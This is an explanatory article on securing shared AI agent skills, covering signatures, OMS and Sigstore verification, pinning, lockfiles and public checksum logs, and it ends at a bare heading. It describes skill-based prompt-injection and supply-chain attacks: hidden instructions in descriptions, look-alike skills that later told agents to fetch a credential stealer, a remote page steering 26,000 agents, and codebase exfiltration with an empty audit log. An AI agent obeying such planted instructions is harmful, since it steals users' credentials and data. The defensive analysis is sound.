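# Signatures, permission manifests, sandboxes, scans and provenance records for shared agent skills

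## What a shared skill contains and what its user has to trust

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads to do a particular kind of task. The agent is a language model inside a program, called the agent runtime, that lets the model read files, run commands and contact other services. Claude Code and Codex CLI are two such runtimes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

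People share skills through registries, which are sites or indexes for finding and installing them. On skills.sh, the registry that the cloud company Vercel runs under the title *The Agent Skills Directory*, one command installs a skill from a public code repository. Qu (2026) reported in *Skills Night* that the registry had just over 69,000 skills on February 20, 2026. By early October, Vercel was reporting one million skills and 280 million installs, according to *Vercel counts a million skills in seven months* (2026), published on the API directory APIs.io. These are Vercel's figures about its own registry. They show very uneven use, with the top 375 skills accounting for 62% of installs and nearly half of all skills having exactly one install. Someone who installs one of those skills has almost no earlier users to learn from.

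### What the folder holds and when the agent reads it

The only required file in a skill's folder is SKILL.md, which contains a short metadata header, called the frontmatter, followed by instructions in plain language. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the header to include a name of at most 64 characters, which must match the folder's name, and a description of at most 1,024 characters covering what the skill does and when to use it. Optional fields hold a license, compatibility notes, free-form metadata such as an author and a version, and an experimental list of pre-approved tools. Anyone can type anything into the author field. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates and images.

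The agent reads a skill in stages. When a session starts, the runtime places the name and description of every installed skill in the model's context, the text the model uses to decide what to do next. This takes up about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. If a request seems to match a description, the agent reads that skill's entire SKILL.md. It opens other files only when the task needs them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a PDF skill that keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file, which the agent opens only when there is a form to fill in.

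An agent can run a skill's scripts without reading them. The PDF skill, for example, includes a Python program that lists a form's fields, and the agent can run it without loading either the program or the PDF into context. This saves tokens, but as Li and colleagues point out, it also means the model gets the script's output without the code that produced it. The agent could read the script first, though nothing in the normal loading sequence makes it do so.

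The description in the header of SKILL.md enters the model's context in every session, including sessions that never use the skill, so an attacker can put instructions there that reach the model from installation onward. A reviewer who studies the body but skims the header could miss these instructions, even though they reach more sessions than the body does.

### How a skill differs from a software package

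Ordinary software packages also bring strangers' code onto a user's machine, and a Python or npm package usually runs with all the rights of the user who started it. Snyk, a security company, overstates their isolation when it says that packages run in isolated contexts, whereas a skill for the agent OpenClaw inherits shell access, read and write access to files, and the credentials in environment variables (named values that a program receives from the session that starts it). The text in a skill distinguishes it from a package better than its access does.

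An agent acts directly on what it reads in SKILL.md, whereas a package's documentation has no effect until a person reads it and acts. Li and colleagues observe that skills do not separate instructions from data. Database software can do this by keeping a fixed query apart from the values that users type into it, so that a value never becomes part of the command. In a skill, the author's instructions and any text the skill fetches while working enter the same context as the same kind of input. Models differ in how they settle a conflict between a skill and its user.

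A skill can therefore be harmful without containing harmful code. If the agent is logged in to a company's accounting system, one sentence in SKILL.md may be enough to make it export the customer list. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes this as misuse of the agent's own files, shell and authenticated sessions without a conventional exploit. Such misuse is also hard to rule out in advance. A typed tool has a schema, a formal description of its inputs that a program can check before use, but *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah et al., 2026) rates skills as only partly verifiable before anyone runs them.

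How much access a skill gets depends on the runtime and its settings. The same folder runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted interface but can run with the user's full local rights in Claude Code, where isolation is optional. Li and colleagues find a mismatch in the format itself between what users approve and what they grant. Users approve a description, and perhaps the files as they are at the time, but the approval carries over to later sessions and to whatever the folder later contains.

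### An example: invoice-mailer

An invented skill, invoice-mailer, will serve as the example throughout. It has three files:

```
invoice-mailer/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── send.py
└── assets/
    └── template.txt
```

Its SKILL.md is short:

```
---
name: invoice-mailer
description: Emails finished invoices to customers. Use when
  the user wants to send invoices.
metadata:
  author: example-books
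  version: "1.0"
---
For each PDF in ~/invoices/outgoing:
1. Read the customer's name and email address.
2. Fill in assets/template.txt.
3. Run scripts/send.py with the address, the text and the PDF.
Then show the user a list of the messages sent.
```

The script, send.py, passes each message to a mail service at api.mail.example and takes the key for the user's mail account from an environment variable. The skill needs to read only one folder, contact one server and use one secret. On a laptop where the agent runs with the user's full rights, the skill can reach every other file and secret that the user can.

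### Hashes, keys and signatures

Three tools from cryptography come up in most of the defenses. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes. The common SHA-256 method gives 64 hexadecimal characters for a file of any size, and a change to any byte gives a different result. If a user has the right hash for send.py from a source she trusts, she can compute the hash of her own copy and compare the two. Defenders also use hashes to find malicious files. After a campaign against skill users in July 2026, security researchers at Zenity Labs published hashes of the malicious skill archives so others could search for exact copies.

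A public key is one of a pair of numbers. Its owner gives it to anyone who wants it and keeps the other number, the private key, secret. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

A signature is a value computed with a private key from a file, usually from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one byte of the file has changed. A successful check shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't show who the holder is, unless the user already has a reason to connect the key with a person or company, or whether the file is safe. The skill format has no dedicated field for a hash or a signature.

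### How invoice-mailer could go wrong

Someone could alter the files after release. Skills circulate as plain folders through copied repositories and aggregator sites that mirror other registries, and whoever controls a copy can edit it. One added line in send.py would send a duplicate of every invoice to a second address. The agent would still show the user a correct-looking list of messages, because the list comes from the script's output.

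An attacker could take over the publisher's account and release version 1.1 through the usual channel. Existing users would receive it as a routine update from a name they already trust. Li and colleagues cite the long record of account takeovers at the package registries npm and PyPI as evidence for this risk. That record seems a fair guide, since many skills come from the same kind of code-hosting accounts.

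A skill's author may intend harm from the start. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that in July 2026 an attacker published look-alike copies of skills for the AI tool Paperclip and left them clean while installs accumulated. On July 11, the attacker added instructions that made agents download and run a credential-stealing program. The counters for that family of skills had passed 1.7 million installs (not distinct users) by August 2. Smaller cases are more typical. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious skills in a set of 3,984, just under 2%, and consider that an undercount.

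A later version of a skill could need more access than the user approved. Suppose a user approved invoice-mailer when it read one folder, and version 2.0 also reads her address book to fill in missing email addresses. An honest publisher might add that feature, and many users would want it. But because her approval applies to the skill's identity and not to particular contents, the new version can gain this access without anybody asking her again.

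Content that a skill loads from outside its folder can change while the folder stays the same. If SKILL.md told the agent to read the mail service's current sending rules from a web page before each run, whoever controlled the page would control part of the instructions. Li and colleagues describe a June 2026 demonstration in which the firm Air Security got a skill accepted into a community repository, advertised it on Instagram, and later put harmful instructions on a documentation page that the skill told agents to consult. The firm gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Every scanner it tried had passed the skill, and a hash of the skill's own files would have matched throughout. The firm also scanned 142,836 published skills and found that about one in eight pointed to an outside source of instructions that the firm considered untrusted. Some skills replace their own instructions.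 Beurer-Kellner and colleagues show one from the site Moltbook that downloads its instructions again on every run, so the site's operator can change what all its users' agents do without any review.

The last possibility is an honest mistake. The script might attach the wrong PDF when two customers share a name, or write the mail key into a log file. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found passwords and keys written directly into 34 skills on the registry ClawHub, and developers had left some of these credentials there by accident. Mistakes also last longer than they need to because people copy skills and often don't update the copies. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) matched 3,709 skills in GitHub projects to originals on skills.sh. About 70% were near-verbatim copies, 53% never changed after adoption, and the copies rarely took in later updates from the original.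 If version 1.0.1 of example-books fixed the attachment error, many copies would keep the old script. Outdated instructions do more damage in a skill than in a manual, because a human reader may notice that a step no longer makes sense and skip it, while an agent may carry it out.

### Six separate questions

Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit the files of any skill from a less-trusted source. The advice is sound, but "trusted" has several meanings here, and evidence that a skill can be trusted in one sense may not show that it can be trusted in the others.

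| Question | A good answer for invoice-mailer | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who released it? | The holder of example-books' key released version 1.0. | The publisher means harm, or a thief has the key. |
| Is it unchanged? | The user's copy matches the released files byte for byte. | The released files were harmful, or a web page they point to has changed. |
| What may it do? | The runtime lets it read one folder and contact one mail server. | It sends an invoice to the wrong customer, within those limits. |
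| What does it do? | In a trial it read three invoices and sent three messages. | It behaves differently on other input or a later date. |
| Who wrote it? | A named developer wrote the script, and an agent drafted the instructions. | A known author made a mistake. |
| Who checked it? | A named reviewer read version 1.0 and approved it. | The reviewer missed something, or the user has version 1.1. |

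People most often confuse the question of who released a skill with that of who wrote it. In the July campaign, the attacker's repository began as a full copy of the real Paperclip project, so the original developers had written most of what the attacker released. A user who recognized the developers' work in the files and assumed they had also published the repository would have been wrong.

Restricting a skill's access is also separate from checking its behavior. A runtime can restrict invoice-mailer to one folder and one server without anyone knowing what send.py does within those limits. The script can also produce three correct messages in a trial on a machine where nothing would have stopped it from reading the user's private keys.

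Users who lack answers to the six questions tend to rely on popularity, which provides none of them and is easy to fake. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security firm Mitiga, whose researchers inflated the download count and reputation of a skill presented as a testing utility on skills.sh. Once a developer had installed and activated it, the skill copied out the entire codebase in four interactions and left the audit log empty.

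## Signing a skill folder

A signature helps answer two of the six questions: who released a skill, and whether the user's copy is unchanged. It shows only that the holder of a private key signed exactly these bytes.

The user still has to link the key to a publisher and decide how much to trust that publisher. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats a signature as a way to tie a claim to whoever makes it. The basic claim is that an artifact has a certain hash, "as attested by identity A". A publisher can also sign a claim about how it built the artifact or about a property such as a test score. The user decides whether she trusts the claimant, then checks the signature. If the claim later proves false, she knows who made it and can stop trusting their claims.

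A plain signature on invoice-mailer carries only the basic claim. It is no evidence that example-books wrote send.py, tested it or thinks it safe.

### The OpenSSF format and skill.oms.sig

NVIDIA publishes skills for its own software and signs them in the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) made the format for AI models, which are also folders of mixed files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presents the format. OpenSSF keeps the specification in the GitHub repository ossf/model-signing-spec, and a Python package called model-signing implements it. NVIDIA has signed the models in its catalog this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It is more tentative about skills, and when it announced the skills program it described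 itself as "publicly experimenting" with signatures.

To sign a folder, the program computes a hash of every file (SHA-256 by default) and writes a list that pairs each file's path with its hash. It then signs the list. For invoice-mailer the list would look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
SKILL.md               7c1e...
assets/template.txt    b04a...
scripts/send.py        e95d...
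```

The paths matter as well as the hashes, since moving or renaming send.py would also break the match.

The program stores the list and the signature in one file, separate from the signed files. Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation describes three layers in this file. The list is in an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. An envelope holds the statement and its signature, and an outer bundle adds what a verifier needs, such as a certificate. In a skill signed by NVIDIA, the file is skill.oms.sig, at the top level of the folder. SKILL.md needs no change, and an agent without OMS support can still load the skill.

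NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* lists three inputs for verification: the skill folder, skill.oms.sig and a certificate file. The certificate is the trust anchor, meaning that the verifier accepts it in advance and bases other trust on it. The verifier uses the certificate to check the signature on the list of file hashes, then hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the list.

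The signature check and the hash comparison both have to succeed. Pico shows why in *Agent Skills Has No Integrity Layer. We Built One*, using a rival format from the company AgentLair. After Pico added one byte to a signed skill's README, the signature still verified because the signed claim was unchanged, and only the hash comparison detected the change.

The certificate has to reach the user by a route that an attacker doesn't control. If it came inside the folder, anyone who altered the files could make a new key pair, sign the altered version and enclose a matching certificate. NVIDIA's arrangement is weaker than it could be, because its instructions have users download the certificate from the same GitHub repository that holds the skills. That is enough to protect against an altered copy on an aggregator site, but it would do little for new users if someone took over the repository,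 since the intruder could replace the certificate and the skills together. A user who had saved the old certificate would see the new signatures fail. Publishing the certificate's hash elsewhere, such as on the company's main website, would give new users a similar check.

### Why the whole folder

An agent may act on any file in a skill, so if only SKILL.md is signed, someone could replace send.py, which handles the mail key, without invalidating the signature.

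Signing each file separately doesn't solve this. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users can then mix and match signed files. Suppose example-books signed an early version of send.py with a bug that attached the wrong invoice. Someone could put that script beside the current SKILL.md, and every signature would be valid even though example-books never released the two together. A single signature over the whole list prevents this.

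Signing a compressed archive of the skill would also cover everything in the folder. Red Hat's objections to that method mostly concern models of many gigabytes and hardly apply to a skill. But the agent loads the unpacked folder, and the archive's signature can't be checked against that folder later.

In practice, "the whole folder" has exceptions. The source code in Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* shows that the package skips .git, .github, .gitignore and .gitattributes by default. These are housekeeping files for a model, but a signed SKILL.md could tell the agent to read its rules from .github/rules.md. Whoever controlled a copy of the folder could then rewrite those rules, and the check should still pass. The same code avoids another gap by stopping with an error if it finds a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, possibly outside the folder.

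Signers can leave out further files. According to Sigstore's *Releases* page, version 1.1.0 of the package records these files in the signature and can skip them automatically during verification. This is convenient for the user but lets the publisher decide what the check covers. Anyone relying on a signature should look at the list of covered files at least once.

The maintainers haven't settled which files a signature may leave out. Bean (2025), in *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, proposed excluding files with names such as *.sig by default, so that reviewers could add signed statements later without breaking the original signature. In April 2026 the project's working group put the proposal on hold until it had a general rule for exclusions. Skill reviewers also need to add statements later, but an agent can read instructions from a file of any name,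 so exempting every .sig file would let an attacker add instructions without breaking the signature.

### Four checks of invoice-mailer

Suppose example-books has signed version 1.0 in the OMS format and a user verifies her copy. The table shows four possible states of her copy. In two of them, somebody has added json.py to the scripts folder.

| State of the folder | Signature on the list | Files compared with the list | Result |
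|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Valid | All three match | Pass |
| One byte of send.py changed | Valid | send.py has a different hash | Fail |
| scripts/json.py added | Valid | json.py is not on the list | Fail |
| scripts/json.py added, unsigned files allowed | Valid | The three listed files match, and the verifier ignores json.py | Pass |

A missing file also fails the check. Red Hat deleted one configuration file from a signed model, and the tool reported "Signature mismatch".

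An extra file can do harm even if the signed SKILL.md never mentions it. Many Python scripts import a standard module called json, and by default Python searches the script's own folder before its standard library. If the attacker's file is named json.py and send.py imports json, Python will load it instead of the standard module. The attacker's code then runs inside a signed script, with access to the mail key, after the verifier has reported success.

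The `--ignore-unsigned-files` option allows this. NVIDIA's documentation recommends the strict check for production releases unless there is a documented reason to permit additions. But the sample command in NVIDIA's announcement includes the option, so a developer who copied it would get the result in the last row.

Users can have innocent reasons to want the option to ignore unsigned files. When one Python file in a skill imports another, Python usually saves a compiled copy in a new subfolder, and that unsigned copy will make the next strict check fail. Deleting such leftovers before the check is safer than ignoring every unsigned file.

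The check also verifies the folder's contents only at the moment it runs. CoSAI recommends verifying right after download and again immediately before use. Repeating the check matters more for a skill than for a model, because an agent with write access to its own skills folder can change a skill between sessions.

### Three ways to connect a key with a publisher

OMS does not specify how a verifier comes to trust the signing key. It accepts certificates, bare keys and short-lived certificates from a service called Sigstore. The mathematics of the check is much the same for all three, but they differ in practice in what the user must know beforehand.

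NVIDIA uses a publisher certificate. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named holder. Users first accept a root certificate, and the holder of its key can then vouch for other signing keys. Users therefore need only one download to check the signatures on all of NVIDIA's signed skills, and NVIDIA could introduce a new signing key without asking them to accept a new root. But the publisher has to guard keys that stay valid for a long time. CoSAI warns that attackers who obtain such keys can sign malicious files, and cites the SolarWinds incident. A company with security staff can guard these keys more easily than a single developer can.

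The simplest design is a bare key with a list of trusted authors. ClawHub's *Skillsign* page offers a small Python tool that works this way and is itself packaged as a skill. It uses Ed25519, a common signature method with short keys. One command creates a pair of keys. Another hashes every file in a folder, signs the list of hashes and saves it in a subfolder called .skillsig. A third adds an author's public key to the user's local list of trusted authors. When the user verifies a skill, the tool reports whether the files are intact and whether the signer, identified by a string such as ca3458e92b73e432, is trusted. It can also list everyone who has signed the folder, in order.

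None of this requires a company or online service. But the string doesn't identify anybody, and if the user gets the key from the same page as the skill, an attacker who replaced the skill could also replace the key. ClawHub's automated assessment of the tool advises checking the key against a fingerprint the author has published elsewhere. It also notes that the tool stores private keys unencrypted in the user's home directory. File permissions keep other accounts on the machine from reading them, but a malicious skill running with the user's full rights could copy them.

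Simon Josefsson (2026) sees the distribution of public keys as generally the weak point of newer signing tools. In a post to the oss-security mailing list, he grants that the older system PGP handles it badly, but he suspects this is because PGP attempts it, while the developers of newer tools have given up on it. His criticism fits skillsign well, since the tool has a command for trusting a key but leaves users to find out whose key it is.

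With Sigstore, the publisher signs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft instead of keeping a long-lived key. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a short-lived certificate that ties a signing key to that account, and the program signs the list of hashes. Sigstore also records the signing in a public log where entries can be added but not removed. The signature file includes the certificate and a proof that the entry is in the log.

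To verify a signature, the user has to specify which account she expects and which login provider it uses. According to Sigstore's documentation, signing works with default settings, but verification has "no sensible defaults". IBM, which signs its Granite models through Sigstore, tells users to check for a particular ibm.com address. Without an expected account to check against, a valid signature shows only that somebody with an account signed the files, and an attacker can open an account in minutes.

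The log helps people notice misuse after the fact. If a thief signed a skill through example-books' account, the signature would appear in the public log. Securesign's *Model Transparency*, a copy of the signing tool's repository, asks publishers to watch the log for signatures they don't recognize. The log doesn't help a publisher who never checks it. Some people dislike that the log is run centrally, but Josefsson doesn't consider this a major problem because outside parties can monitor the log.

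Sigstore seems the best fit for a small publisher such as example-books. The publisher has no key file to lose, and a customer can recognize an email address more easily than a string of hexadecimal characters. A large company that signs many skills and doesn't want to rely on an outside service has good reason to prefer its own certificates.

### From "signed" to "safe"

It is easy to slide from "this skill is signed" to "this skill is safe". Written out in full, the inference needs five premises.

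1. The verifier checked everything the agent will use. This fails if the user allows unsigned files or if somebody edits the folder after the check. It also fails whenever a skill takes instructions from a web page, as in Air Security's demonstration.

2. The key belongs to the publisher the user has in mind. The attacker behind the look-alike Paperclip skills could have signed every one of them with a key of his own. A user who saw the word "verified" and didn't check the name would have felt safer than before, with no good reason.

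3. The publisher chose to release these files. A thief who has the key, or the account behind it, can sign too.

4. The publisher means no harm. No verifier can test this. An author who plans to steal credentials can sign the stealing script honestly, in the sense that it really is his. Pico makes the point in four words: "Identity is not safety."

5. The files do what an honest publisher believes they do. If send.py sometimes attaches the wrong invoice, the signature preserves the mistake exactly. A publisher may also sign a folder that it copied from someone else and barely read.

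Verification gives some support to the premises about coverage and the key, and almost none to the others. NVIDIA states in its documentation that "signing does not prove a skill is safe", only that the released skill is the one that was signed. It tells users to read the scan report and the skill's information card as well.

If the user already has good reason to trust releases from example-books and knows which key or account it uses, a valid signature gives her the same reason to trust this copy. She no longer has to trust the mirror or registry that delivered it, which CoSAI considers a main benefit of signing. This is useful because people often copy skills between repositories.

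A signature also makes publishers somewhat more accountable. Once researchers confirm that one skill is malicious, users can distrust everything else signed with the same key. This has little effect on a determined attacker, who can easily create a new key, but it matters more to a publisher with a reputation to lose.

### Who checks signatures today

As of October 2026, the Agent Skills specification has no signature field. A publisher can put a signature in the free-form metadata map or add a file such as skill.oms.sig, but a runtime that implements only the specification won't look for either, so it will load signed and unsigned folders the same way. The specification's validation tool checks the header and naming rules.

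AgentLair has proposed filling the gap with a signed token that contains the publisher's verified web domain and a hash of the folder. The token would be kept in the metadata map or in a separate file. When Pico described it, the company had a working demonstration but hadn't yet built the service to issue the tokens. specification.website's *Agent Skills discovery* page describes another draft, led by the network company Cloudflare, under which a website lists its skills in an index with a SHA-256 hash for each. The hash would expose a file that changed between the site and the user. The listed fields don't include a signature, so anyone who controls the site can change the skill and its hash together.

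Users of NVIDIA's skills check the signatures themselves by installing the verifier, downloading the certificate and running the command, or they set up an automated system to do it. The ClawHub page for skillsign, a signing tool, shows the results of two security scans but no signature status.

The agent tool Bernstein checks signatures by default when it installs skills from its catalog. According to Bernstein's *Skill catalog with signed manifest installs*, each entry gives a skill's source and the hash of its contents, and the publisher can sign the entry with an Ed25519 key. The installer refuses an entry whose signature is missing or invalid unless the user passes --allow-unverified, in which case the audit log records the installation without a signer's key. However, the catalog publishes the public key in the same file as the entries, so someone who could rewrite the catalog could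 replace the key and sign every entry again. The installer would accept the new signatures unless it had kept the old key.

A user shouldn't assume that any other registry or runtime verifies signatures unless this is documented. Tools for AI models are more developed. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a program that validates signed models on Kubernetes, a system that runs software across clusters of machines.

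Automatic checks depend on the verifier working properly. Sigstore's release notes list a bug, fixed in version 1.0.1 of the model-signing package, that made the command-line tool report success even when verification had failed. An installer that relied on the tool's exit code would have accepted an altered folder.

Where signature checking is optional, an attacker can get around it even more easily by deleting skill.oms.sig. The altered folder then looks like an ordinary unsigned skill, and only a user who knew that the publisher signs its releases would notice that the signature was missing. NVIDIA's checklist for users therefore starts with confirming that the signature file is there.

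## Publisher identity, versions and revocation

Suppose a user's verifier accepts the signature on invoice-mailer 1.0. She still doesn't know whether the key belongs to the bookkeeping firm she has in mind, whether 1.0 is the version she should be running, or whether example-books still controls the key. The publisher computed the signature once, at release, so it will stay valid even if a thief later copies the key or a corrected version comes out.

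### How skills get their names

The name in the header of SKILL.md does little to identify a skill, since two skills called invoice-mailer may be unrelated. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.43 million public skills and found that 58.73% shared a name with another skill.

Registries usually identify a skill by its source as well as its name. The directory skills.sh shows each skill's source repository and originating organization, and GitHub's install command takes an account and a repository before the skill's name. In both cases, an account name such as "example-books" shows only that somebody registered it on GitHub first. Anyone who takes over the account can release skills under its name.

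A stranger can also take over a publisher's old name. When a publisher renames a GitHub account, GitHub redirects the old repository addresses but makes the old account name available again. If a stranger registers that name and creates a repository with the same name as the original, the redirect stops working and old installation instructions point to the stranger's files. GitHub retires the names of some heavily used repositories to prevent this, but a small publisher's repositories may not qualify. Authors who rename or move a skill can also request a redirect on skills.sh, according to the site's *Contact* page.

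ClawHub has its own accounts and names. In July 2026, OpenClaw's *CLI* documentation described three ways an owner can change where a skill's name leads. The owner can rename the skill, which redirects the old name to the new one; merge it into another skill, which redirects its name to that skill; or transfer it to another user, who has to accept it. None of these changes requires agreement from the people who have the skill installed. If an owner deletes a skill, ClawHub reserves the name for 30 days. After that, a note or script that gives only the short name could lead to a different publisher's skill.

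ClawHub's staff settle disputes over names. According to OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*, they ask claimants for public evidence such as control of a web domain, the history of a GitHub organization, or a matching name on npm or PyPI. Staff can transfer the name, hide the listing or decline the request. This process works for a company with a public record, but the author of a first skill may have little evidence to offer.

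### What a badge adds

Some registries mark publishers they recognize. The *Official* page on skills.sh lists skills from "the companies and organizations that build the technology", including 291 from Anthropic and 102 from Cloudflare. With such a label, the site's operator vouches that an account belongs to a particular company, which a key alone can't establish.

But the label is on a web page, so a user who receives the folder from a colleague can't check it against the files. Someone who steals a recognized account and releases a new version may also get the label. A signature can still be checked after any number of copies, but the user has to find out whose key it is. A registry could combine the two by signing a statement that contains the publisher's confirmed name, the skill's name and version, and the hash of the folder. Users could check that statement long after download, even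 if the site had closed.

Anyone can type "officially verified" into a skill's description, where both users and models will read it. OpenClaw's *Publishing* lists words that publishers may not use as topic labels on ClawHub, including "official", "verified", "audited" and "trusted-publisher", but the list doesn't cover descriptions.

Before accepting a release, ClawHub checks that the publisher's access token is valid for the chosen owner. The token is a stored secret, so anyone who copies it can publish. For plugins, which are separate from skills, ClawHub offers a safer method called trusted publishing. GitHub's automation service issues a short-lived credential that identifies the repository and workflow making the release, and ClawHub checks these against the settings on record. In July 2026, OpenClaw described trusted publishing as available only for packages, and its skill-publishing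 workflow still relied on a stored token.

### Pinning and lockfiles

A user who installs a skill by name gets whatever the name points to that day, even if the publisher is the right one. Pinning fixes the installation to particular bytes, but people also use the word for weaker arrangements, so it helps to check what the installer records. In Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, a commit is a recorded state of the files, identified by a hash of its contents and history. A branch is a line of work that moves forward with each new commit, and a tag is a label on one commit.

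| What the installer records | Example | Who could change the files behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | example-books/invoice-mailer | Whoever controls the name |
| Branch | main | Anyone who can push to the repository |
| Tag | v1.0 | Anyone who can move the tag, unless the release is locked |
| Commit | 9c41e7... | Nobody, though the host could delete it |
| Hash of the folder | 51d0ab... | Nobody, wherever the files come from |

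On April 16, GitHub (2026) launched `gh skill`, a command that supports pinning to a tag or a commit. If the user doesn't specify a version, `gh skill install` takes the latest tagged release, or the current state of the default branch if there are no releases. Publishers can also turn on immutable releases, which even the repository's administrators can't alter. GitHub claims that users who pin to a tag are then "fully protected" if an intruder takes over the repository. This holds for existing releases, but the intruder can still publish a new one, which the next person to install without specifying a version will get. GitHub states that it doesn't verify the skills themselves.

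The command writes the source repository, the version reference and a hash of the source folder into the header of SKILL.md. These fields address a complaint from Claude Code users, cited by Jia and colleagues, that copied skills lose their source and version. But adding them changes SKILL.md, so if example-books signed the original file, the installed copy should fail a strict signature check even though nobody has tampered with it. A user who wants both the added fields and a signature check has to verify the published folder before installing it. The fields also don't protect against someone who alters a copy, because that person can edit them too.

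A lockfile is a record of exactly what a project has installed, which lets another machine install the same things. Astro's *lockfile* page describes one for its skill installer, Rosie. With invented values, the entry for invoice-mailer would look like this:

```
invoice-mailer example-books/skills v1.0 9c41e7... 2026-10-01T09:00:00Z pin skill
```

Each entry lists the skill's name, source, version reference, commit and installation time, and whether it is pinned or updates automatically. Entries marked `auto` also have a commit hash, so a reader who sees the hash but misses the `auto` setting could think the skill is pinned. A skill installed from a local folder has no commit hash.

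ClawHub's `pin` command only freezes the copy already on the machine, so later updates skip it. Even a forced reinstallation stops with an error until the user removes the pin.

A recorded hash is useful only if the installer refuses files that don't match. GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (April 9, 2026) reports that OpenClaw could install plugin archives from ClawHub without enforcing the integrity data that came with them.

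Pinning the folder also doesn't pin the software its scripts install. If send.py fetches the newest release of a mail library, the library's maintainers can change what the skill does while every file in the folder stays the same. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a scanned sample, 2,830 of the 2,871 skill listings with dependencies had at least one dependency without a fixed version. For 75 listings, a dependency led to a host that an outsider might be able to take over.

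Some of these dependencies are hard to find. In Jia and colleagues' data, more than 70% of the npm and PyPI packages entered a skill through other skills it reused. A lockfile that lists only the skills a user chose would miss them. Jia and colleagues recommend that developers record the pinned version and source repository of anything a skill reuses. OpenClaw's rules for ClawHub address a small part of the problem by prohibiting skills that run the latest version of a remote npm package in a way reviewers can't readily examine.

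### A patch that asks for a new secret

Suppose example-books releases invoice-mailer 1.0.1. The new version fixes the attachment error and also reads the key to the user's accounting system, so it can look up missing email addresses. The user may not want a mail script to have her accounting key, even though the publisher is honest, the signature is valid and this is the newest version.

She can't tell from the version number whether the change is small. By convention, an increase in the last digit means a small fix, but ClawHub's publishing command increases it for any changed skill unless the publisher chooses another version number. A rewritten send.py and a corrected typo would both be published as 1.0.1 by default.

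Automatic updates won't necessarily warn her either. ClawHub's update command fingerprints the local files and, if they match a published version, updates them without a prompt. It refuses to update, or prompts first, only when the files match no known version, usually because the user has edited them. This check protects her edits but doesn't compare what the old and new versions can access. GitHub's command can also update every unpinned skill without a prompt. If the accounting key is already in an environment variable, version 1.0.1 can use it on the next run.

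If she has pinned 1.0, nothing happens until she decides to upgrade. She then needs to see which secrets, servers and commands are new. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* asks publishers to declare the environment variables their skills require, which at least gives her something to compare. But as long as she stays on 1.0, she keeps the attachment error. The outdated copies that Gao and colleagues found suggest that many users are already missing fixes without having decided to.

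A waiting period is a compromise in which the installer ignores each new release for a set time, so that researchers and scanners have a chance to find problems first. Some package managers have begun to offer this, typically with delays of one to three days. It works well against a malicious release detected within hours. It would do little about 1.0.1, because nobody is likely to report a feature added in good faith as an attack, and it would leave users with the attachment error for a few more days. An exception for urgent fixes would help, but attackers could also label their releases as urgent.

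The delay also has to restart with every release. A rule based only on the skill's age would have let through the instructions that the attacker in the July campaign added later. ClawHub keeps new releases out of search and installation until its automated checks pass. This hold is useful, but it can end as soon as the checks pass, so it doesn't guarantee time for human review.

### Old versions and public logs

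An attacker who controls a mirror could keep offering version 1.0, whose signature is still valid, after 1.0.1 fixes a flaw in it. This is called a rollback attack. An installer can resist it by recording the highest version it has accepted and refusing anything lower unless the user insists.

A first-time user has no such history, but the publisher or registry can sign a statement that 1.0.1 is the current version, valid for a few days, say. The installer rejects the statement once it expires, so a mirror can't hide newer releases indefinitely by resending an old statement. The Update Framework, an established design for software updaters, uses both methods.

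The skill format doesn't require a version, and Jia and colleagues found that few skills declare one. A skill that does have a version may also belong to a repository with a separate release number. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills, each with a version string independent of the repository's release number. An installer has to compare the right one.

Version numbers don't stop a publisher, or someone who controls the registry, from giving most people one copy of version 1.0 and a chosen victim another, both with valid signatures. The Go programming language has defended against this since 2019 with a checksum database, a public log run by Google that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The first time anyone requests a version of a Go package through the system, the database computes its hash and adds an entry. Go's installer compares later downloads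 with that entry. If the author moves the version's tag to different files, the hashes no longer match and the installation stops.

Users can check that the log is intact without trusting the operator. The operator hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until one hash represents the whole log, and signs that hash. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular one, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes, since 2 to the 20th power is slightly more than a million. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so independent observers need to compare the signed hashes they receive.

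Sigstore's log records that an account signed some files, but the same account can sign two different folders that are both labelled invoice-mailer 1.0. Go's checksum database, by contrast, allows only one hash for each name and version. Skill registries have rarely, if ever, adopted such a rule, though a registry that already computes a hash for every release would have most of what it needs. A log with this rule would show that a user received the same release as everyone else, including any researcher who had examined it, but not that the release was safe.

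### A stolen key

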